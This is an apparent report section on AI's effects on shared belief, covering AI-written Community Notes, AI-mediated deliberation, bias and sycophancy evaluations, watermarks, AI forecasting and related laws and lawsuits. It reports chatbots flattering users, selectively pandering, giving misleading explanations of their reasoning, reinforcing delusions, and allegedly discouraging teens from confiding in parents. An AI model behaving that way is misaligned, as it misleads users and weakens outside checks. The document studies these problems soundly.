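X has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025, though human raters still decide which ones appear. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built an LLM writer that submitted 1,614 notes over three months. X displayed 13% of them, compared with 18% of the notes people had written on the same posts. But people could write their notes earlier, because X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, and earlier notes collect more ratings. In the individual ratings, politically moderate raters scored the AI's notes about 10 percentage points higher than human notes. Raters also thought the AI's notes used more neutral language and better sources.

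This advantage shrank towards the political extremes. In the fitted model, it disappears at a viewpoint of about 0.55 on the right and −1 on the left, on a scale where −0.5 to 0.5 covers most of the range. If echo chambers are more common among people with extreme viewpoints, AI's neutral tone may help least with the people most likely to be in them.

AI writers wrote 7.4% of all notes in their first seven months, according to R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), and X displayed their notes at more than twice the rate of human-written ones. By June 2026 one AI system, X's own Community Writer, was producing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones. It selects posts that seem likely to earn a note, drafts several notes with two versions of the chatbot Grok, and discards drafts that raters would probably reject. It also deletes published notes that get poor early ratings,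 which saves volunteers' time. On posts where it and another writer both proposed notes, it was first 60% of the time.

Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones, and 42% of the posts with a displayed note had no human note. Their figures also suggest that AI notes replaced some human ones. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. If the Community Writer still produced 52% of them at the end of that year, everyone else produced about 11% fewer than before. AI may not have caused this decline, since Truong and colleagues cite evidence that contributors were already becoming less likely to stay. But volunteers may see less reason to write when an AI note already exists, and the four-year review reports that new contributors are more likely to stay if X publishes their first note.

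X's team trained one of the note-writing models on people's helpfulness ratings. Chatbots also learn to flatter from training on ratings, though here a note gains nothing by pleasing only one camp. The model could still learn to avoid true claims that one camp would never accept. Indicator, a publication about online deception, objects that power over the notes is passing to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers, whose systems determine which topics and languages get attention. The advantage of local aggregators over one global AI is a reason to want several independent note writers.

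Collaboration between people and AI has been less successful so far. Since February 2026, Grok has drafted some notes and revised them in response to volunteers' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that the suggestions made these notes more helpful, especially when a volunteer challenged the main claim. But X displayed them less often than notes written by people or AI alone, largely because too few people rated them.

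### Dishonest raters and unmoved authors

Because a note needs support from both camps, either one can block it. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, helpful notes stopped appearing once about 12% of raters consistently marked them down. X runs additional checks for coordinated rating, so blocking notes this way would probably be harder in practice. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) showed that coordinated raters could also fake agreement between the camps, and X has since added protections.

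X shows Community Notes to everyone, so the notes can reach people in an echo chamber who haven't opted in, but a correction may not change what a user posts afterwards. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a correction, using similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared as a comparison. Overall, corrected users posted as much as before, with no detectable drop in misleading posts. The quarter of accounts with the most misleading posts before the correction posted 10% more afterwards, and there was weaker evidence that their misleading posts increased by 8%.

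This is consistent with these authors taking the correction as proof of outsiders' hostility, but they may also have been enjoying the attention. The study covers only authors, who have a reputation to defend, so their readers may be easier to convince.

### A machine that looks for common ground

Community Notes handles one post at a time. The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, tries to find a position that a whole group can accept. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the steps:

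1. Each member writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system counts these rankings as votes and shows the group the leading drafts.
5. The members choose one and criticise it, and the system uses their criticisms to produce a revised version.

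A ranked vote favours compromise when a group is evenly split. Suppose two members want to lower the voting age, two don't, and one wants a local trial first. If everyone else ranks the trial second, it beats each alternative by three votes to two, despite being only one person's first choice. But if three members wanted the lower age and two didn't, the lower age would win, so the vote alone gives a minority little protection. In the experiments, the criticisms helped because the revised statements gave minority views more than their proportional weight.

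The experiments took place in 2023 with 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), and the results came out in 2024. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that over 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Groups also became less divided.

The system didn't check whether participants' opinions were accurate, so a group that believed the same rumour would have received a well-written statement of it. The groups had no more than five members, and Tessler and colleagues worry that statements for larger groups could become bland. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in stages, but they haven't tested this. Some critics object to the goal itself, arguing that a system built to produce consensus may work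 against free discussion.

Later research raises doubts about whether people would take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a survey of 1,850 Germans in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. *Habermolt* (2026) tries to reduce the effort of taking part by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This could bring in many more participants, but they might never read and respond to a statement that includes their opponents' views, which may be what changes minds.

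A member of an echo chamber would have to agree to take part and then trust a mediator that outsiders had built. But participants deal only with the mediator, which could help because they can make a concession without their own side watching.

### What AI companies measure and promise

Changes to an ordinary chatbot reach people who would never sign up for a deliberation. OpenAI, in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%. However, every model that Conlon and Schwardmann tested still favoured the user's leaning. Both results can be right, because a chatbot that has stopped obviously flattering users can still give them a lopsided list of reasons.

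*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) tested chatbots on 1,350 pairs of requests that asked for the same kind of help from opposing political positions. A language model judged whether the chatbot had helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%, though newer models have since replaced most of these. A high score is good evidence that a chatbot doesn't refuse one side's requests or give them weaker answers. But the test doesn't measure accuracy, so a chatbot that argued equally well for and against a proven fact would score well. It also used single requests, so it would miss the kind of drift towards the user's views that *AI Pandering* found over whole conversations.

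Companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells them to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting their own views, and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. One reason it gives is that a model talking with so many people could have an outsized effect on society. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to flatter users or steer them towards an agenda. Outsiders can hold the companies to these rules, but the rules aren't evidence that the models follow them.

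In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Finnveden suggests testing an AI's effect on users directly. Researchers would ask people factual questions about related topics after they had talked with the AI. If people did systematically worse than before, the AI might be misleading them even if each of its statements was true, so the test could catch an AI that panders to users by selecting facts they want to hear.

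Better defaults would reach people in an echo chamber only while they kept using a mainstream chatbot. People tend to see a chatbot that challenges their views as biased, so a more balanced one could drive some of them to a partisan competitor. An instruction to be accurate has the same weakness.

### Where a text or picture came from

Provenance marks record the origin of a file. With Content Credentials, a widely backed standard, a camera or image generator attaches a signed record of how it made the file, and editing software can add later changes to the record. Anyone can verify the signature, but the record is easy to lose. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight social platforms, and only one told users that the video wasn't real.

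A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself. In a simple version for text, a secret key labels half of all words "green" and the model slightly favours those words. A person writing 200 words would use about 100 green ones, give or take 7, so chance is very unlikely to produce 140. But rewording the text weakens the watermark, and someone running an open model can leave it out altogether.

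Detectors need no cooperation from the model's developer, but they make more mistakes. Visokay and colleagues found that detection wrongly flagged 4.5% of human pages in English and caught 72% of AI pages. At those rates, if 12% of the pages on a group of websites contained AI text, humans would have written about three in ten of the flagged pages. That may be acceptable for estimating AI's share of the web, but it is a poor basis for accusing a particular author.

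Even a perfect AI detector couldn't show whether a claim was true. An AI-written summary of a drug's side effects may be accurate, and people make up rumours without AI. A real photograph of a 2015 flood would still have a valid record of its origin if somebody posted it as a picture taken this morning. Context notes are better suited to that problem, and X's Community Writer checks whether the picture in a post matches the one in the source it cites.

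Provenance records can still help people avoid counting the same evidence twice, for example by showing that several recipe sites have one owner. Members of an echo chamber are less likely to benefit, because they would have to trust whoever signed the records.

### Forecasts that can be checked

AI has recently become very good at forecasting. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won the forecasting contest before. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

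This is strong evidence that AI can improve shared judgment on questions that get settled within months. A town council deciding whether to build a flood barrier could get forecasts of its cost and completion date as good as a professional team's, probably for much less money. Both sides of the debate could look up how often the system had been right. The contests don't show that people would accept the forecasts, and they provide little evidence about questions that take decades to settle or have no factual answer.

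Finnveden proposes studying how to answer long-term questions by experimenting with ones that take one to twelve months to settle. Researchers would find out which kinds of argument lead to accurate forecasts, then have AI use them on questions nobody can check yet. They would also instruct some AI systems to subtly mislead their users and see whether the users noticed. If people ended up with terrible forecasts, nobody should rely on AI's advice about the distant future without better safeguards.

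Human forecasting has never caught on widely, but Finnveden expects AI forecasting to do better, partly because developers already measure AI's performance with numbers. A prediction that comes true may be harder for members of an echo chamber to dismiss than an expert's opinion, since they can see the result for themselves. In Gooen's fictional scenario, however, agents kept their users' loyalty by matching the best forecaster's predictions for the next month while disagreeing with it on everything else.

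### Designs nobody has tested at scale

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes five tools that build on these ideas. Some have early prototypes, but nobody has shown that the tools would improve a society's beliefs.

| Tool | What it would do | A likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Community notes for everything | Add context to misleading claims on any website | To be fast, notes would appear on the strength of AI's prediction of how readers would rate them |
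| Rhetoric highlighting | Flag loaded language, unsupported claims and misused sources | Expensive to run on everything a person reads |
| Reliability tracking | Score public figures on their facts, predictions and promises | People with bad scores would attack the tracker or set up their own |
| Epistemic virtue evals | Test AI systems for bias, flattery and manipulation, and publish rankings | Developers could train their models to do well on the test |
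| Provenance tracing | Show the chain of sources behind a claim | Errors could build up along the chain |

The cost per person depends mostly on how many people use the same result. Forethought estimates that a note on a post would cost 1 to 10 cents, which is trivial if thousands of people read it. Highlighting the rhetoric in an hour of one person's reading could take 3 million tokens, the word fragments that AI companies charge for, and would cost at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds of dollars.

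Getting people to use the tools is a harder problem, because they work best with many users and most people won't go looking for them. Forethought therefore suggests building them into existing platforms or making them for experts whom others rely on. Neither approach would necessarily persuade people in an echo chamber. If a highlighter kept flagging the speeches of someone's favourite politician, that person could switch it off or install one that flagged only the other party. To score claims on controversial topics, Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources to trust, but people in an echo chamber could then pick sources from inside it to judge their own leaders' claims.

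The tools could still help even if not everyone used them. In what Forethought calls a high-honesty equilibrium, public figures lie less because lying usually hurts them, so people can reasonably trust what they hear. If enough voters, journalists and employers checked reliability scores, a politician might become more careful even in front of supporters who never looked at the scores, unless those supporters were the only people the politician needed.

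Finnveden suggests that projects meant to last should tackle problems that more computing power won't solve by itself and avoid work that companies already have strong reasons to do. Hand-written rules for spotting bad arguments would probably fail the first criterion, because a later model could do the job without them. Experiments on which forms of argument help people find the truth seem more promising. By these criteria, the bridging rule in Community Notes looks more durable than any of the AI writers that now use it.

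*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a proposal from Google researchers, sets out what people should expect from AI systems that gather and produce knowledge on their own. Developers would have to show that a system is competent in its field, honest about the limits of its knowledge, and open to being proved wrong. For each conclusion, the system should provide a record of its evidence, how it weighed conflicting sources, and what would change its answer. Such a record could be misleading, because current models often give a plausible explanation that doesn't match how they reached the answer. The proposal also suggests testing systems in a simulated social network, for example by having some agents try to erase evidence of a historical event and seeing whether others restore it.

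The requirement to state what would prove a conclusion wrong might help a little with echo chambers. A distrustful user wouldn't have to trust the AI's developer if she could check the deciding evidence herself, such as whether a road had flooded. The requirement would help much less if the evidence was a journal article by scientists she had learned to distrust.

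## Laws and institutional proposals

Companies can adopt or drop most of the protective designs described so far. Laws could require these designs, but current laws mostly address two fairly narrow wrongs: hiding that AI produced something, and manipulating people in ways that seriously harm them. They do much less about software that filters what people see, or about millions of people relying on the same few systems.

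### Europe's ban on manipulation

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2, 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies when an AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause them to decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. This must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A regulator doesn't need to show that the company intended any of this.

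The official guidance recognises physical, psychological and financial harm, and a false political belief doesn't fit easily under any of these. The covert chatbot in Kalla's field experiment would probably have been lawful under this ban, because changing someone's mind about an economic policy doesn't seriously harm them. The ban is more likely to cover the chatbot that advised Eugene Torres to take more ketamine and break off contact with his family, but the company could reply that the effect was incidental and that it had taken suitable precautions. The guidance also exempts false statements that a chatbot makes by mistake, provided the company has warned users that this can happen.

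Open persuasion is mostly allowed. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the guidance as accepting arguments that appeal "to reason and emotions" if the system's objectives are clear. In July 2026, the European Union adopted amendments to the Act that left the ban on manipulation unchanged and added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

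### Labels for AI content

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has also required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Developers must put machine-readable marks in synthetic text, images, audio and video. Organisations must visibly label any deepfakes they publish, and any AI-written text they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

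The July amendments gave providers until December 2, 2026 to add the machine-readable marks to systems that were already on the market. This duty has applied to most current chatbots for only a few days, so it is too early to judge compliance.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the duty to label text narrowly. A news summary that a chatbot writes for one user doesn't count as published, so it needs no visible label. An AI-written article doesn't need one either if a person has reviewed its substance, including the facts, and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A spelling check or a review by another AI system is not enough. The exception gives publishers a reason to pay for substantive human review, which may help readers more than a label would. But it also means that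 a European newspaper could lawfully publish AI-written articles without saying so, as many American ones do.

The AI Act doesn't require platforms to show labels on what their users post. The guidelines only encourage them to preserve the marks, and most platforms in *The Washington Post*'s test didn't tell users that a marked video was AI-generated. China's labelling rules, in force since September 1, 2025, require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata, and platforms must check for the hidden ones. If a platform finds one, it has to tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds none but detects other traces of AI, it has to say that it suspects the content is AI-generated.

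Labels on AI-generated content can expose an impersonator or a fake photograph, but experiments give little reason to think they make people harder to persuade. Cheng and colleagues found that telling people a reply came from AI didn't reduce its influence, and chatbots swayed voters who knew the AI would try to persuade them.

### Feeds on very large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to regulating filtering. It applies its strictest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year they must assess "systemic risks" from their services, including harm to public debate and elections. They must then reduce these risks and pay for an independent audit. They must also offer at least one version of each feed that doesn't use profiling (automated analysis of a user's personal data).

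The experiments on feeds suggest this last right will have modest effects. Newest-first feeds didn't measurably reduce polarisation on Facebook and Instagram, and they didn't undo the algorithm's influence on X. Researchers assigned the feeds in those experiments, whereas the law only offers a choice. People who like what the algorithm shows them have little reason to switch.

These duties apply to a chatbot only if the European Commission designates it as a very large service, or if it is part of one. Even then, a right to switch feeds would help little against an assistant that selects facts to suit its user, because the selection happens within each answer.

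### American limits on regulating speech

Several US states regulate companion chatbots. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California also requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human, and to repeat this at least every three hours to users they know to be minors. Neither law limits how much a companion chatbot may influence its user's opinions, which was Barnes's worry.

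More than half of US states restrict election deepfakes, usually by requiring a label or by banning them shortly before a vote. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two of California's laws. One restricted the distribution of deceptive election content, and the judge found that it violated the right to free speech. The other required large platforms to block such content, which conflicted with a federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

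Legislators in the United States can't avoid First Amendment limits by targeting only falsehoods. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and rejected the argument that false statements lose constitutional protection merely for being false. In 2024 a majority of the Court wrote that a state may not interfere with a platform's choice of posts just to achieve a better ideological balance. The law is less settled on how far chatbots' own answers count as protected speech.

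The federal government has more freedom over what it buys. A presidential order of July 2025 directed agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that models should not favour. It doesn't bind private users, but a developer that wants government contracts might find it simpler to adjust the model everybody uses than to maintain a separate one for the government.

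### Suing over flattery

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI under laws that protect consumers from deception. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that Arizona also alleges ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents, friends or the authorities what they have told it. If that is true, the chatbot has been weakening one of the best outside checks a teenager has. OpenAI answered that it already has protections for children and will keep improving them.

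These are allegations, and the number of suits makes them look better supported than they are. The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Other states have acted separately. Florida sued in June, claiming that ChatGPT's tendency to affirm users makes them emotionally dependent and pushes them towards paid subscriptions (Quartz, 2026). The same month, 42 states demanded records from OpenAI, including some on sycophancy (Harvey, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, 2026). California sued in November over what it calls deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

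A court can decide whether OpenAI misled customers about its chatbot without deciding which political claims are true. A settlement could also change the chatbot for everyone, much as Meta agreed in August to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. But consumer law works best when somebody has suffered an obvious injury. If the chatbot's flattery made 100 million people slightly too sure of their political views, hardly any of them would have grounds for complaint.

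The table compares how far each of these measures reaches.

| Measure | Hidden AI origin | Harmful manipulation | Filtering | Reliance on a few systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, manipulation ban | Partly | Yes, if harm is significant | No | No |
| AI Act, disclosure and marking | Yes | No | No | No |
| Digital Services Act | No | Partly | Yes, on very large services | No |
| China's labelling rules | Yes | No | No | No |
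| US companion-chatbot laws | Yes | Mainly self-harm | No | No |
| US election-deepfake laws | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| US order on neutral AI | No | No | Slant in government systems | No |
| State suits against OpenAI | No | Yes, if courts agree | No | No |

The last column is empty partly because regulators usually look for harm to individuals from particular uses. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* argues that reliance on shared models can do damage through the combined effect of many answers that are individually harmless and within the rules.

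### Rules for paid persuasion

Finnveden isn't sure what a law against harmful persuasion should say, but suggests starting with live AI conversations that a political campaign pays for. Finnveden considers requiring the campaign's chatbot to cite a source for every claim or take the same position with every user. A law could also restrict one organisation from paying another to change what its chatbot says.

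Citations would be little help to listeners, who have no time to check dozens of claims. They would help journalists and rival campaigns check the claims afterwards, but not notice what the chatbot left out. Finnveden thinks it would plausibly be good if the requirement made campaign chatbots too dull to talk to.

Kalla's covert chatbot, which argued against whatever each user believed, would have broken a consistency rule. Such a rule would also discourage chatbots that tell each party's supporters what they want to hear. However, a chatbot that pushed every user towards the same candidate would comply, so the rule protects against fragmentation but not homogenisation. Campaigns also wouldn't lose much by obeying it, since personalisation adds little to persuasion.

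The restriction on sponsorship seems the most promising of the three. It resembles existing rules on hidden advertising, and nobody has to judge whether the sponsored claims are true. But it wouldn't stop a developer from slanting its chatbot for its own reasons.

Finnveden proposes testing such rules before adopting them, by measuring how much harder they make it to instil false beliefs and how much less useful they make AI to honest users. Costello and colleagues ran something close to this test when they told GPT-4o to be accurate. This worked well as a company's instruction, but a law requiring it would need an official to decide what counts as accurate.

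### Audits and access to data

Audits of slant have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose auditors give a chatbot 100 pairs of opposing political claims, and the evidence clearly favours one side in ten of them. An accurate chatbot would treat both sides equally only on the other 90, so it would score 90% for even-handedness. A law that required 95% would force it to misrepresent the evidence on at least five pairs. If auditors published the answers along with the score, readers could see whether a chatbot lost points for bias or for accuracy.

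Auditors also need information from inside the company. Finnveden suggests that developers describe their training in enough detail for outsiders to see where bias might have entered. Finnveden also proposes working out what skills and equipment opposition parties or allied governments would need to check the main claims themselves. A citizen who distrusts the government's auditor might believe one from the opposition.

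The EU now has many of the necessary powers. Under the July amendments, its AI Office can order a company to provide access to an AI system and explain it, inspect the company's premises and appoint outside auditors. These powers cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large platforms and search engines. But the office can use them only to enforce the AI Act, which has no general rule against political slant. The amendments also let companies process sensitive personal data to look for certain biases, though companies don't have to look for them. The amendments legally recognize the feedback loop by mentioning cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

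Researchers also need data. The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from very large platforms, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. Similar access to chatbot records could help answer questions that ordinary experiments are too small or too short to settle, such as whether heavy users abandon false beliefs more slowly than others. This access would put privacy at risk, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. As a partial solution, researchers could submit their analysis to the company and receive only totals, while an independent body checks that the company ran it on the right data.

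### Independent sources and rival providers

Governments could counter knowledge collapse by paying for reporting, research and public reference works. This would be much easier to defend politically than deliberately making AI less accurate. But a newspaper that depends on a local council for money may hesitate to investigate that council.

Vouchers would spread that power. In the newspaper town, the paper needs 4,000 subscriptions but has 3,000. If every household received a voucher for one subscription to any news source, the paper would survive as long as existing subscribers kept paying and people spent 1,000 vouchers on it. Members of an echo chamber would probably spend their vouchers on their own outlet, but they couldn't close other outlets.

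Having several AI providers would also help, by making it less likely that most systems get the same question wrong. Suppose five systems each get a question wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, most of the five will be wrong together less than 1% of the time. If all five are built on the same model and so make the same errors, the figure is 10%. Five providers therefore offer little protection unless their systems differ in data and training. One drawback is that people may split into factions, as in Gooen's scenario, which begins with several competing agents and ends with each faction loyal to its own.

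Governments can encourage variety in AI by buying from a wider range of suppliers. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* recommends this because when public bodies depend on a few developers, it warns, the values in those developers' models shape public decisions without anyone having voted for them. Finnveden proposes a non-partisan agency that uses AI to advise on policy, modelled on the Congressional Budget Office, which the US Congress set up in the 1970s to reduce its own dependence on the president's budget staff. Such an agency would make the government less reliant on companies' AI, and its advice might be less partisan than advice from a system developed under the president.

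### Who decides what is true

Any institution with the power to define good information can use that power to protect its own mistakes. In 1948 the Soviet government made the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's rejection of genetics official doctrine. Geneticists lost their posts, and the doctrine remained dominant until the mid-1960s. A Soviet student who wanted to check it would have found the same doctrine in the textbooks, in the journals and at the academy.

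AI could make an officially enforced error harder to correct. Lysenko suppressed genetics in the Soviet Union, but biologists in other countries kept studying it, so the evidence against him kept growing. If an official standard governed the chatbots that answer questions, tutor children and help write research papers, fewer people would come across contrary evidence, and the next models would be trained on what those people wrote. A law meant to prevent epistemic lock-in would then cause it, even if the regulators were honest but too sure of a mistaken view.

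Official approval could do harm even if the regulator never censored anything. In the bridge example from *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, 100 users and an AI that trust each other at 0.09 find the right answer because the number of users multiplied by the two trust levels is 0.81, which is below 1. If a government seal of accuracy raised the users' trust to 0.12, the product would be 1.08, and the group would settle on a wrong answer.

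Governments have already shown some interest in controlling what AI systems say. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and to improve accuracy. The American order on neutral AI is far more limited, but under it a government also decides which ideas count as ideology. A later president could reverse that definition, which makes lock-in less likely but gives people less reason to regard the standard as neutral. Companies also make mistakes when deciding which claims to allow. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made, and it stopped in May, after debate about the virus's origin had reopened.

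A few developers already decide how chatbots answer questions about vaccines, through their training data, raters and written rules, and they can change those rules without a vote or a public hearing. Leaving everything to companies therefore doesn't avoid the problem. The objection is a reason to limit any single body's control over information, whether a ministry's or a company's.

Many of the proposals can work without anyone officially deciding which claims are true. For example, a regulator can require companies to reveal who paid for a chatbot's answers, give researchers data or let users switch providers. Somebody still has to judge which texts concern the public interest and which risks are systemic. Such rules also achieve less than a perfect censor would, since a chatbot that discloses everything can still be wrong. But a mistaken rule about truth may stop people from arguing that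 it is mistaken, which a mistaken disclosure rule does not do.

Where some judgement of content is unavoidable, legislators can divide the power to make it. Rival parties could each appoint auditors to publish separate findings, and rules could expire after five years unless legislators renew them. A useful test of any proposal is whether its supporters would accept their opponents administering it. Most could probably accept opponents enforcing a duty to disclose sponsors, but few would accept them having the power to order chatbots to correct misinformation about the government.
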